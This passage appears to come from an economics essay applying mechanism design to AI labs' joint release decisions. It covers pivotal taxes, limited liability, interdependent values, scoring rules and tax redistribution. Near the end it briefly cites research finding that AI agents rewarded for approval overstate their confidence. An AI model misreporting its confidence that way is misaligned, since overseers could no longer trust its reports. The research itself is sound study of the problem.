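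With three or more outcomes, a designer who insists on truthful reports has few other options. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) sets out a result that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979. It assumes that payoffs are value minus payment, that participants may value the outcomes in any way, and that each outcome can result from some set of reports. Then every decision rule that payments can make truthful is an affine maximiser. Labs choosing among full release, release to vetted customers and holding the model back could therefore weight the labs' reported values and add a public term to each option, but could use no other kind of rule.

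The theorem can fail when values are bounded. Mishra and Sen repeat an example with two participants, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1, in which a truthful rule is not an affine maximiser. They also prove that, even with such bounds, a truthful rule that treats all outcomes alike must maximise a weighted sum of participants' values. A public term is meant to favour some outcomes, so a designer who uses one cannot rely on that result.

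Having only two outcomes leaves even more freedom in choosing a rule. Marchant and Mishra point out in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives* that Roberts's theorem does not hold in that case, and their *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments* (2015) recovers it only by adding an independence condition. Majority voting, for example, is truthful but is not an affine maximizer. For a go-or-hold decision, payments can make any rule truthful as long as raising a report never turns go into hold. The labs could agree, for instance, to release a model only if the total is above zero and no lab reports a loss greater than 5. With K at zero, B would then pay 5 instead of 6 to force a hold. The loss limit would protect a single lab that faced ruin, which a plain sum does not.

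### When a lab cannot pay its tax

All of these rules assume that a lab pays what it owes. Suppose release is worth 6 to A, but A can pay at most 5. The other reports sum to −7, and K is zero. If A reports 6, the total is −1, so the outcome is hold. If A reports 8, the total is +1, so the outcome is go. A then owes 7, pays the 5 it has, and comes out 1 ahead, even though the labs' true values sum to −1.

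A profits from the lie because it stands to gain more than it can be made to pay. A lab that could pay the full value of its preferred outcome would not profit from such a lie.

The operator could therefore demand a deposit from each lab and refuse any report larger than the deposit. A would deposit 5 and report 5, and the outcome would be hold. But in the original example release is worth 9 to A. If A could still deposit only 5, the reported total would be −2, and the labs would lose a release worth 2 to them. This could easily happen, because A must pay the deposit before the release but earns most of its gain afterward. A bank might lend against the expected revenue if it believed A's forecasts.

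Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) analyses a similar trade-off in accident law. Requiring people to own a minimum amount before they engage in a dangerous activity keeps out those with the least to lose, but also some whose gain exceeds the expected harm. In his model, the best requirement is always below the full harm. By analogy, the operator might accept reports somewhat above the deposit and tolerate a few profitable lies.

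### Harm larger than the company

A cap on what a lab can lose also distorts honest reports. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considers people and firms that cannot pay the full damages a court might award. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electric company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on its safety.

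If a lab worth $200 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. Even if the law makes the lab liable for all of it, the lab counts only 1 percent of $200 billion, or $2 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. It can therefore report its net value honestly and still leave out $8 billion. The public term has to include that $8 billion, but it should not include the other $2 billion, because the lab has already subtracted the compensation it expects to pay.

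Compulsory insurance would make the developer count the missing amount in its own report. Suppose an insurer covered every loss in the five-lab example, 7 for the labs and 4 for outsiders, and charged A a premium of 11. The premium would cancel A's commercial gain of 11, so A would report 0. The other labs, now covered, would report only their commercial effects of −3, −1, +2 and 0. The sum is −2, the same as with the public term, and only B would pay a tax, of 1. The insurer would estimate the danger, and it would lose money if its estimate were too low.

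That company has to monitor its customer, however, because Shavell shows that if insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, full cover removes the firm's reason to take care, and the firm may behave worse than it would with only its own assets at stake. A lab's internal security seems hard to observe from outside. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, acknowledges in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. He proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, which would encourage the few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he drew on nuclear power to propose compulsory insurance and a legal cap on liability well above what a developer could pay, and therefore above the limit that bankruptcy already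 imposes.

After the worst catastrophes there may be nobody left to settle a claim. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence and therefore has the leader put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deployment. The leader forfeits the money for a breach that others can verify early, such as deploying without an independent safety certificate, and otherwise gets it back once the deployment has proved safe. A larger sum raises the value at which the leader chooses to deploy, but this only helps if the leader has the money.

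### When money is a poor measure

Insurance premiums and public terms both put a price on things people do not normally buy, including their lives. Pivato thinks the pivotal mechanism is ideal when participants have purely financial interests, as when firms choose between road plans for an industrial district. Lost sales and new customers are financial interests of this kind. For goods that affect people's wellbeing rather than their income, he finds it unclear what a sum of dollar amounts means.

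One reason is that richer participants report more dollars for the same benefit. Let uᵢ be the benefit that participant i gets from an outcome, measured in wellbeing, and cᵢ the wellbeing it gets from an extra dollar. Its honest report is uᵢ/cᵢ, which is higher for a rich participant because its cᵢ is low. The richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income in 2007, and Pivato calculates that if reports rose in line with income, this tenth could effectively control the outcome. Among labs, E might report −1 because the danger is small or because it has little money, and the operator cannot tell which.

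The proof that honest reporting is best subtracts the tax from the value dollar for dollar, so it can also fail when there are wealth effects. Suppose A values a full release at 9 and a release to vetted customers at 5.5, compared with hold. It has 4 in cash, and every dollar it pays beyond that costs it two because it must borrow on bad terms. A therefore reports the most it would pay, which is 6.5 for the full release and 4.75 for the restricted one. If the other reports set the prices at 3 and 0.5, A prefers the full release, which gives it a net gain of 6 instead of 5. But the operator compares 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 with 4.75 − 0.5 = 4.25 and picks the restricted release. A could get the full release by reporting 8 for it.

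Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, prove that no redesign fully solves this. Their result concerns participants like A, for whom the extra amount they would pay for one outcome over another changes with the price they are already paying. They assume that there are at least three outcomes, that participants may have any ordinary money values, and that all but one of them might also have a preference like A's. They consider mechanisms that use no lotteries, can reach every outcome, never pay participants, and never leave anyone worse off than with their least favourite outcome and no tax. The only truthful mechanisms of this kind let a single participant choose at fixed prices. The theorem requires truth-telling to be exactly optimal in every possible case, so it does not imply that a lab with slightly uneven borrowing costs would gain much by lying.

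The theorem does not apply to a choice between only two outcomes, go and hold. Each lab reports the most it would pay to get its preferred outcome, and Clarke's tax gives it no reason to misreport, even if money does not have a constant value, because one of the two outcomes is always free. Added fees or rebates could change that, since they affect how much a lab can spare. Ma and colleagues also assume that some price is high enough to deter a participant. This assumption fails for A when it owes 7 and can pay only 5, so limited liability removes the incentive to report honestly even with two outcomes. Even when reports are honest, adding them up still favours richer labs.

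*Domain expansion of the pivotal mechanism* (Hashimoto and Saitoh, 2010) extends Clarke's mechanism to some other settings where payoffs are not linear in money. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (Wagner and Meir, 2023) describes a mechanism for groups that choose both a common tax and how to spend it. The designer can infer how each member trades money against public goods from that member's ideal budget, provided the designer has correctly specified the general shape of everyone's preferences. Labs could use this mechanism to set the size of a shared fund for safety testing, but a decision to release or hold a model involves no common tax from which to infer the trade-off.

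Pivato's own fix replaces the tax with a lottery. Participants rate each outcome between 0 and 1, and the operator calculates the pivot tax from these ratings. A participant whose tax is 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of paying a fixed fee. For participants who judge gambles by expected utility, the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability of paying, so it no longer matters that the value of a dollar varies. The operator sets higher fees for richer groups and adjusts the fees after each vote until every wealth group has the same average influence.

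The adjustment needs many voters and a long series of votes. In one of Pivato's examples, equalising ten wealth groups to within 1 percent takes about 507,000 people. With only five labs, somebody would have to choose the fees by judgement, and the labs would lobby over them as they would over K. Pivato also doubts that either version suits decisions that mix large financial stakes with other kinds, such as regulations on goods and services, and a frontier release surely involves such a mix.

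*A non-monetary form of Clarke pivotal voting*, also by Pivato, replaces payments with a risk that pivotal voters will be excluded from future votes for a long time. This would deal with both wealth and insolvency, because every lab has a vote to lose regardless of how much money it has. But a lab that expected one release to put it permanently ahead of its rivals would have little use for its later votes.

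## When one lab's evidence changes what release is worth to all

The pivotal mechanism assumes private values, but evidence of danger breaks that assumption. If A's engineers find that their model can be tricked into attacking the computers it runs on, that lowers what release is worth to every lab that an accident would hurt, including labs that have never seen the model. Economists call values interdependent when an outcome's worth to one participant depends on what another participant knows. Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependent Public Projects*, give the example of drilling rights, where one bidder's information about the oil affects what the rights are worth to the others.

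Suppose A finds a flaw that lowers every lab's net value by 1, and nobody else knows about it.

| Lab | Value without the flaw | True value with the flaw | Value as the lab sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +8 | +8 |
| B | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| C | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| D | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| E | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | −3 | +1 |

The right decision is hold. But if every lab honestly reports what it believes release is worth to it, the sum is +1 and the outcome is go. A pays a tax of 7 for a release worth 8 to it, so it gains 1. The other four labs expected to lose 7 in total but lose 11. The outcome is wrong because A's report includes only its own share of the harm, and no report includes the other four labs' shares.

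The operator could instead ask A about the flaw and use the answer to recompute every lab's value. If A discloses the flaw, the total is −3, the outcome is hold, and A gets 0. If A says nothing, the total is +2, the outcome is go, and A again pays 7, gets 8 and keeps 1. So A hides the flaw. With private values, each lab did best by reporting honestly because it could not influence the sum of the others' values. Here A can, because disclosing the flaw would raise the others' losses, and therefore A's price, from 7 to 11.

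### A price that A's report cannot move

If the severity of the flaw is the only thing A knows that the operator does not, a different price solves the problem. Let s be how much the flaw lowers each lab's value from release. Release is then worth 9 − s to A and −7 − 4s to the others, for a total of 2 − 5s, so it is the right decision only if s is below 0.4. At s = 0.4, the others would lose 8.6 from release. The operator charges A that amount for any release, whatever severity A reports.

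With no flaw, A pays 8.6 for a release worth 9 and gains 0.4. With a flaw of 1, release is worth only 8 to A, so A would rather disclose the flaw and accept a hold. A flaw of size s makes release worth 9 − s to A, which is above 8.6 exactly when s is below 0.4, so A wants a release exactly when the group should. When the price depended on A's report, A would have hidden any flaw smaller than 2.

*Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) extends Vickrey's auction along these lines. The winner pays the lowest fixed bid that would still have won, given how the other bidders' values respond. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) presents a version for group decisions in general. The price of moving from one outcome to the next is the others' loss at the point where the best decision changes.

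The operator still has to know how a flaw of a given severity would affect each lab. Dasgupta and Maskin consider that requirement unrealistic, because one bidder may not know what form another's evidence takes. They let each bidder submit a schedule that states its bid for every value the others might have. A lab in B's position could likewise report how its loss would change if C's or E's loss turned out larger than expected.

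Honesty also becomes a weaker kind of equilibrium. B's loss now depends on a flaw that only A can report, so honest reporting is B's best choice only if A is honest too. If B suspects A is hiding something, B has reason to exaggerate. In what economists call an ex post equilibrium, honesty is best for each participant whatever the others know, as long as the others report it honestly.

Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, examine what happens if a designer keeps the older standard, under which honesty must be best even when the others lie. In their leading example, two bidders each have evidence measured from 0 to 1 in K equal steps, and each bidder's value is its own evidence plus β times the other's. If βK is greater than 1, a bidder's chance of winning cannot depend on its own report. With 20 steps, the designer can use the reports only if β is at most 0.05, and with a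 continuous scale, the designer cannot use them if β is above 0.

### Findings that please the developer and alarm the rest

Charging at the turning point works only if evidence that makes release better for A also makes it better for the group. Economists call this a single-crossing condition. The flaw satisfies it because it lowers both A's value and the total, but a dangerous capability that customers will pay for violates it because it raises A's value while lowering the total.

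Suppose A discovers that its model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Each step of this capability raises the value of release to A by 1, because security firms will buy access, and lowers its combined value to the others by 3, because attackers will use it too. After k steps, release is worth 9 + k to A and −7 − 3k to the others, for a total of 2 − 2k. The model should therefore be released when k is 0 but not when k is 2. Yet A values release at 9 in the first case and 11 in the second, so any price low enough for A to want the beneficial release (9 or less) also makes it want the harmful one. Dasgupta and Maskin show the same failure with two oil drillers, where a larger oil field raises the value of drilling for the driller who learns its size, but raises it more for a rival with lower costs per barrel.

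According to *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025), when single crossing holds and each lab's evidence can be summarized by one number, a designer can combine the evidence into a single score and compare it with two thresholds. The project goes ahead if the score is above the higher threshold, does not go ahead if it is below the lower one, and goes ahead with a fixed probability if it is in between.

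Without single crossing, the guarantees are poor. Cohen and colleagues study a choice among m public projects whose values are never negative, and they assume that evidence matters less to a participant when the others' evidence is already strong. They show a case where no truthful mechanism, even one that uses lotteries, can guarantee more than 1/m of the best possible total, which is no better than picking a project at random. They get a much better guarantee, a quarter of the best total, for projects that some people can be kept out of, such as swimming pools. That guarantee doesn't apply to A's release, because the operator cannot keep B out of its effects.

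### Profit and risk together

So far we have assumed that the operator knows A's profit. In practice, A has private information about both its profit and its model's flaws, which causes a deeper problem than private information about only one of them. Two situations illustrate this, with the other labs as before.

| | A's value before any flaw | Flaw | True value to A | True total | Right decision |
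|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest profit, sound model | 8 | 0 | 8 | +1 | go |
| High profit, flawed model | 9 | 1 | 8 | −3 | hold |

Release is worth exactly 8 to A in both situations, so any price that makes A want release in one makes A want it in the other, and A will send whichever report leads to release. A price of exactly 8 would leave A indifferent, and A might choose correctly, but the same conflict arises between a profit of 8.5 with no flaw and a profit of 9.5 with a flaw, and no single price can make A indifferent in both pairs.

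Dasgupta and Maskin prove this for an auction in which each driller privately knows its own costs and part of the quantity of oil. A driller that knows of more oil but has higher costs can have the same reason to bid as one that knows of less oil and has lower costs, although its rival cares only about the oil. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove more generally that, except in special cases, no mechanism always reaches the best decision in equilibrium when participants' evidence is independent and at least one participant's evidence has two or more dimensions. This holds even if honesty only has to be best on average, given that the others are honest, and the budget does not have to balance.

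The special cases are those in which the participant and the group trade one kind of evidence against the other at the same rate. Here the rates differ. For A, one extra billion of profit makes up for a flaw of 1, but for the group it takes five billion, because the other labs bear four fifths of the harm. The rates agree if values are private or if A's evidence affects all labs equally in every respect, but with almost any other numbers they differ. Even a very weak dependence between the labs is enough to rule out a perfect mechanism, though the mistakes would then usually be small.

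Jehiel and Moldovanu note that with only two outcomes, a designer can still find the best imperfect rule fairly easily. The rule treats A's two pieces of evidence as one number, A's value for release, and uses the average harm to the others at that value. Suppose the other labs see a 30 percent chance of a flaw of 1, and A's value for release gives no information about it. Their expected loss is 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, which should be the price. The ordinary pivotal mechanism produces this price without modification if the other labs allow for hidden flaws in their reports.

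At 8.2, A releases a sound model worth 9 to it and holds back a flawed one worth 8. But the developer of a safe model in effect pays for the others' suspicion, so A also holds back the sound model with a modest profit, whose release would have gained the group 1. If A's profit before the flaw is 9.5, it releases a flawed model, which leaves the group 2.5 worse off.

The other labs may regret their reports as well. Suppose the reports other than B's sum to 4.5, and B allows for a possible flaw by reporting −4.3. The model is released. If B then learns that the flaw is real, it loses 5 and wishes it had paid 4.5 for a hold. An ex post equilibrium rules out such regrets. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that when evidence has several dimensions and values are interdependent, the only rules without lotteries that have such an equilibrium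 are constant, outside special cases. The group would have to choose release or hold in advance, whatever the evidence.

In *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, Bikhchandani (2006) points out that this theorem applies only if at least two participants care about the difference between any two outcomes. An auction may not meet this condition, because a losing bidder may not care whether the object goes to another bidder or stays with the seller, and Bikhchandani constructs a workable auction for that case. All five labs care whether A releases, so the theorem covers them.

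A designer can reduce regret by publishing less. *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (2006), a note by Jehiel and the same co-authors, describes an auction in which each bidder has one private and one shared piece of evidence. If the auctioneer reveals only the bids, no bidder wants to change its own bid afterwards, because a bid only partly reveals the evidence behind it, but some would want to if the evidence itself came out. This stability is awkward for labs because it depends on B not finding out what A knew.

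These impossibility results apply when A has all its evidence before the procedure begins, the labs' evidence is independent, and the operator settles payments when the group decides. Economists have found ways to avoid the impossibility by dropping each of these conditions.

### Agreeing on terms before the sales forecast

Zik's *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities* models evidence that arrives in stages. In his example, a government may sell a plant to a firm. The firm first runs a test that reveals its cost per unit, which matters to consumers as well as to the firm. It then chooses from a menu of options to buy the plant, where a lower purchase price comes with a higher upfront fee. The firm learns its fixed cost only after choosing an option, and then decides whether to buy.

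The same method can separate A's sound and flawed models. Suppose A finishes its safety tests before it knows whether its net value, leaving any flaw aside, will be 9 or 13, which are equally likely. The group should release a sound model in both cases, but a flawed one only at 13, where the total is +1. The operator offers two contracts:

- A pays 2.75 now and may release later for 7.
- A pays nothing now and may release later for 11.

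With a sound model, A expects to gain 4 from the right to release at 7 and 1 from the right to release at 11. The difference is 3, so A pays the fee. With a flawed model, the two rights are worth 3 and 0.5. The difference is only 2.5, so A takes the second contract and later releases only if its profit turns out high. In both cases, A's choices lead to the right decision without anyone inspecting the model.

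Zik's condition requires the evidence that arrives first to matter more, relative to the later evidence, to society than to the buyer. A flaw costs the group five times what it costs A, while a billion of profit is worth the same to both, so the safety tests have to come first. However, developers tend to have a fair idea of demand long before they finish testing, and A could secretly prepare a sales forecast before choosing its contract.

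### Checking one lab's evidence against another's

Labs that test similar models will often find related things, so their evidence is seldom independent. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that an auctioneer can exploit this kind of correlation by adding a side bet to each bidder's payment. The bet's outcome depends on what the other bidders report. An honest bidder breaks even on the bet on average, but a bidder who lies should expect to lose money, because the bet's odds are based on the evidence they reported rather than the evidence they have.

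Suppose B runs a weaker safety test on A's model, which raises a warning 50 percent of the time if the flaw exists and 10 percent of the time if it does not. If A declares its model sound, it must accept a bet in which it pays 2.7 after a warning and receives 0.3 otherwise. With a sound model, the bet is worth 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.7 = 0 on average. With a flawed model, it is worth 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 2.7 = −1.2. This expected loss is larger than the gain of 1 from hiding the flaw, so A discloses it. The bet also distinguishes the two situations in which release was worth 8 to A, because the chance of a warning depends on the flaw and not on A's profit.

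The bets can become very large. If B's test raised a warning 11 percent of the time with the flaw and 10 percent without it, A would have to risk more than $90 billion for the bet to deter it. Jehiel and Moldovanu say such schemes are not very intuitive and may need unlimited transfers. An honest developer can also lose. If A's model is sound but triggers a false alarm, A pays 2.7 on top of its tax of 7 and ends up 0.7 worse off than under a hold. Mezzetti (2003), in *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, warns that the scheme may therefore fail when participants dislike risk or have limited liability.

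The operator must also know the odds quite precisely, and a new kind of model has no track record from which to estimate them. B's result must be reliable too, because a rival that could invent a warning could cost A billions. If only someone with access to the model's inner workings could find a flaw, B's test would give no information about it and no bet would help.

McLean and Andrew Postlewaite later proposed a milder approach in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*. They call a participant informationally small if its evidence would seldom change the conclusion much once everyone else's evidence is in. Such a participant can gain little by lying about shared facts, so small additions to the VCG payments are enough to restore honesty. A developer whose model nobody else has seen is about as informationally large as a participant can be, but labs can change this. If three outside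 teams had tested the model thoroughly and reported their results, A's silence about the flaw would rarely alter the decision. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's pacing plan could have this effect, provided the operator saw their findings.

### Paying on results

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) assumes the labs' evidence is independent and delays the payments instead. The labs first report their evidence, and the operator chooses the outcome with the highest total value. Once the labs have experienced the outcome, each reports what it gained or lost. Each lab then receives the sum of the others' reported gains and losses, minus a charge that it cannot influence.

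If A hides the flaw, the others report losses of 11 instead of 7. A then pays 11 for a release worth 8 and loses 3, so it prefers to disclose. If the model is sound and the profit modest, A pays 7 for a release worth 8 and keeps 1. The mechanism reaches the right decision in both cases, which the earlier impossibility result seemed to rule out. Mezzetti shows that this works in general, with any number of dimensions. It still works if the results depend partly on chance, as long as the participants care only about averages.

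The labs' second reports are a weak point. B's own payment does not depend on the loss it reports, so B has no financial reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Under the ordinary pivotal mechanism, a competitor that misreported to raise A's tax risked changing the decision and owing a tax itself. After a release there is no decision left to change, so B can claim a loss of 50 at no risk. The operator would have to rely on audited losses, and auditors would struggle to tell which customers left because of A's model.

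The charge is also harsh on other labs that give warnings. Suppose B discovers the flaw instead of A. To avoid a deficit, Mezzetti's version of the pivot tax charges B the highest total that the others could have had under any evidence B might have held, which is 6. If B discloses the flaw, the model is held back and B pays 6 for a warning that saved the group 3. B still prefers this to keeping quiet, which would leave it with a loss of 9, but it might prefer not to have looked for flaws at all or to have stayed out of the procedure. A smaller charge would leave B better off, but somebody would have to cover the deficit.

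Catastrophe causes the most serious difficulty. The risk figures in the example are averages, but an accident either happens or doesn't. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the other four labs $500 billion if the model is sound and $900 billion if it is flawed. Without an accident, their only loss is commercial and totals $2 billion. A therefore pays $2 billion in 99 cases out of 100, whether or not it hid the flaw. The remaining $5 billion or $9 billion of its average payment comes entirely from the one case in which it owes $502 billion or $902 billion.

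If A could pay only $100 billion after an accident, its average payment for releasing the flawed model would fall from 11 to about 3, and it would gain 5 by hiding the flaw. Under the plain pivot tax of 7, collected on the day of the decision, it would gain only 1. So when harms are rare and very large, payment on results can give a developer more reason to hide a flaw than the pivot tax it was meant to improve. A deposit or insurance could restore part of the payment if labs could still report their losses after the accident.

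Delay weakens the scheme even when the harm is moderate. Zik notes that payoffs often become known long after the decision, which makes it impractical to base payments on them. An attacker might not find a flaw for years, and by then several newer models could also contribute to the harm.

### Forecasts that a hold never tests

The group could also pay an outside evaluator with no sales at stake for accurate forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster does best by stating its true belief. The Brier score, for example, penalizes the forecaster by (r − ω)², where r is the forecast probability of an accident and ω is 1 if the accident happens and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, its expected penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when r equals p.

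A release decision interferes with scoring a forecast, because the forecast determines whether there is an outcome to score it against. Suppose the group releases the model only if the forecast risk is 1 percent or less. An evaluator that believes the risk is 2 percent and says so causes a hold, so its forecast is never tested. If the evaluator is paid too much after a hold, it will warn against safe models to avoid being scored, and if it is paid too little, it will approve dangerous ones.

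The operator can set a payment in between by deducting 0.0099 after every hold, which is the expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast of 1 percent (0.01 × 0.99). An evaluator then prefers an honest forecast and a release if it believes the risk is below 1 percent, and a hold if it believes the risk is higher. But forecasts of 2 percent and 50 percent now earn the same amount, so the evaluator has no reason to report how dangerous a withheld model is. The labs would want to know the size of the risk before deciding how long to wait and how much to spend on repairs.

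This is an instance of a general limit. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that when reports drive the decision, a principal can get honest answers only about the expected value of the recommended option, as Lovén, Do and colleagues recount in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026). Yiling Chen and co-authors had earlier shown a way around this limit. The decision maker commits to choosing every option with nonzero probability, however bad its forecast, and scales up the scores of unlikely choices to compensate.

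For the labs, that would mean randomly releasing, say, 1 in 100 of the models they believed to be flawed, and multiplying the evaluator's score by 100 in those cases. In the five-lab example, this reduces the group's payoff by only 0.03 on average, a small loss in return for honest forecasts. But the labs would have to release a model they believed to be flawed whenever it was selected, and a government that learned of the plan would surely stop them. If the evaluator expects the labs to back out, its forecasts for withheld models are again untested.

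It is easier to get honest advice from the evaluator if the operator asks only whether to release or hold. The operator could give the evaluator 1 percent of the five labs' combined gain or loss. If the flaw were present and the model were released, the evaluator would receive $90 million if all went well and owe $12 billion after an accident. Its average loss would be $30 million, so it would recommend a hold. An evaluator that could not pay the $12 billion would consider mainly the $90 million gain and recommend release.

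A cannot take the evaluator's place, because it profits from approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that a forecaster rewarded for both accuracy and approval will overstate its confidence in cases below the approval threshold whenever it values approval more than the accuracy it gives up. They study AI agents that must report their confidence before acting, but a lab forecasting the safety of its own model has the same two motives.

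## Where the tax money goes

In the five-lab example, release is worth $2 billion to the labs in total, but A pays a pivot tax of $7 billion, so together they end up $5 billion worse off than under a hold. Tossing a coin to choose between release and a hold would have been better for them, because it involves no tax and yields $1 billion on average.

Returning the tax money to the labs gives some of them a reason to misreport. If each lab gets back 1.4, B can gain by reporting −5 instead of −4. The model is still released, but A's tax rises to 8 and B's share rises to 1.6. C and E can do the same. Capping A's tax fails too, because a lab that pays less than the harm it causes can profit from exaggerating.

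### Why the payments cannot always sum to zero

Take two labs with net values v₁ and v₂. Honest reports and the right decision require Groves payments, so lab 1 pays h₁(v₂) − v₂x and lab 2 pays h₂(v₁) − v₁x, where h₁ and h₂ are the free terms and x is 1 for go and 0 for hold. These payments sum to zero only if

h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁) = max(v₁ + v₂, 0).

So the right-hand side must equal a function of v₁ plus a function of v₂. To test this, let each lab's value be +1 or −1.

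| | v₂ = +1 | v₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ = +1 | 2 | 0 |
| v₁ = −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the split existed, each diagonal of the table would sum to h₁(+1) + h₁(−1) + h₂(+1) + h₂(−1). But one diagonal sums to 2 and the other to 0, so no such functions exist.

The same test works for five labs. If each lab's value is either +1 or −4, there are 32 combinations. The test adds the positive part of the total for every combination with an even number of losing labs and subtracts it for every combination with an odd number. The result is 5, because the total is above zero only when all five labs gain. For the taxes to balance, it would have to be zero, because each free term ignores one lab's value and so appears equally often with a plus and a minus and cancels out.

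The proof assumes that the labs' values can vary continuously. Without that assumption, payments outside the Groves form might work. For example, if two labs could each value release only at +1 or −1, they could agree to release the model only if both voted for it. Neither lab would have a reason to lie, and they would reach the correct decision without any payments.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, in general, no procedure for such a decision can at once make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the best outcome and always balance the budget. Mark Walker showed in 1980 that this conflict persists even when the permitted preferences are far more restricted. Hashimoto and Shiozawa (2016) point out in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms for Public Decision with Money* that, by Holmström's theorem, lotteries do not remove it either. They note a few exceptions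 when the decision is how much of something to provide and the designer knows the exact shape of everyone's preferences.

The labs therefore have to let money leave the group, accept some wrong decisions, or settle for a weaker guarantee of honest reporting.

### Paying an outsider

The 7 that A pays is a loss only to the labs. If the operator gives it to a national treasury or a hospital, that recipient gains 7, the labs lose 5 compared with a hold, and the world as a whole is 2 better off. The people whom an accident would hurt are attractive recipients because they send no reports that a payment could distort.

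However, the recipient then has a financial interest in a close decision, because close decisions raise the most tax. In the example, it would collect 9.8 instead of 7 if B reported −5.9, because A's tax would rise to 8.9 and D would pay 0.9. This report would cost B nothing, so even a small favour might persuade B to make it. A recipient that also advises the labs on risk or publishes evaluations of the model could push the decision toward a tie without any such deal.

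The labs must also not care how the recipient spends the money. Suppose the taxes pay for safety research, and B values each dollar of that research at ten cents. B then gains 0.1 by reporting −5 instead of −4, and loses nothing unless it has misjudged the other reports. This is a problem because labs and governments would probably find a safety fund the easiest use to defend. A treasury is a safer recipient, provided it does not return the money as subsidies to AI companies.

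### Cavallo's rebates

The operator can return money safely if no lab's refund depends on its own report. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) proposed a way to do this. For each lab, the operator keeps the other reports fixed and finds the lowest total tax that any report from that lab could have produced. The lab receives 1/n of that minimum, where n is the number of labs. The lab's actual report is among those considered, so each refund is at most 1/n of the tax actually collected, and the operator never runs a deficit.

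With no limits on reports, this method returns no money, because the lowest possible tax is zero for every lab. If the other labs' reports sum to more than zero, as they do for B, a report of +100 would push the total so far toward go that no lab would be pivotal. If they sum to less than zero, as they do for A, a report of −100 would do the same for hold.

This changes when there are known limits on what each party could report. Suppose everyone knows that A and D can only gain from a release, and that B, C and E can only lose.

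| Lab | Allowed reports | Report that gives the lowest tax | Who would then pay | Lowest total tax | Rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or more | 0 | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 or less | 0 | A pays 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 or less | 0 | A pays 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 or more | +8 | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 or less | −7 | E pays 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

In B's row, if B reports zero, the reports other than A's sum to −3, so A pays 3. A larger reported loss for B raises A's tax until B's report reaches −6, where the outcome switches to hold and B owes 6. The minimum is therefore 3, and B receives a fifth of it. E's minimum is at the other end of its range. If E reports zero, A pays 6, but if E reports −7, the outcome is hold, E pays 3, and B and C are no longer pivotal.

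The rebates return 2 of the 7, which still leaves the labs 3 worse off than a hold. More of the tax can be returned when more is known about the labs' gains and losses. If everyone also knows that A gains at least 8, then A always pays 7 and its own rebate is 1.4. But these known limits must be true. If B has quietly agreed to resell A's model and would gain from its release, a rule that forbids B to report a gain forces it to lie.

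Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, study a project whose cost the participants share, and find the same dependence on limits. Cavallo's rebates are always zero when the shares are equal, but can be positive when they are unequal. In one example, a project costs 100 and three participants would pay 10, 40 and 50. The second values the project at 10 and the third at 70. The first can lose at most its share of 10, so the total tax is at least 10 whatever it reports, and it gets a third of that minimum back.

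They also prove that with equal shares, no other Groves mechanism that avoids deficits leaves the group at least as well off as the pivotal mechanism in every case and better off in some. Laffont and Eric Maskin had already proved a similar result for two options with no project cost. A designer who wants to return more money in some cases must therefore keep more in others.

### Rules built for the worst case

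In the standard model, n participants consider a project that costs 1. Each values the project between 0 and 1, and each keeps its share of the cost if the project does not go ahead. The efficiency ratio is what the participants together end up with after taxes, divided by the larger of their total value for the project and its cost. A rule's guarantee is the lowest ratio it can produce, which is only 1/n for the pivotal mechanism.

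Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gives a compact rule for three participants, whose guarantee of 2/3 is the best possible. Two cases show how it differs from the pivotal mechanism:

- One participant values the project at 1 and the others at 0. The operator keeps 2/3 under the pivotal mechanism and 1/3 under Guo's rule.
- Each participant values the project at 1/3. The operator keeps nothing under the pivotal mechanism, because nobody is pivotal, but it still keeps 1/3 under Guo's rule.

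So each participant in the second case pays 1/9 on top of its share of the cost, for a decision about which nobody disagreed.

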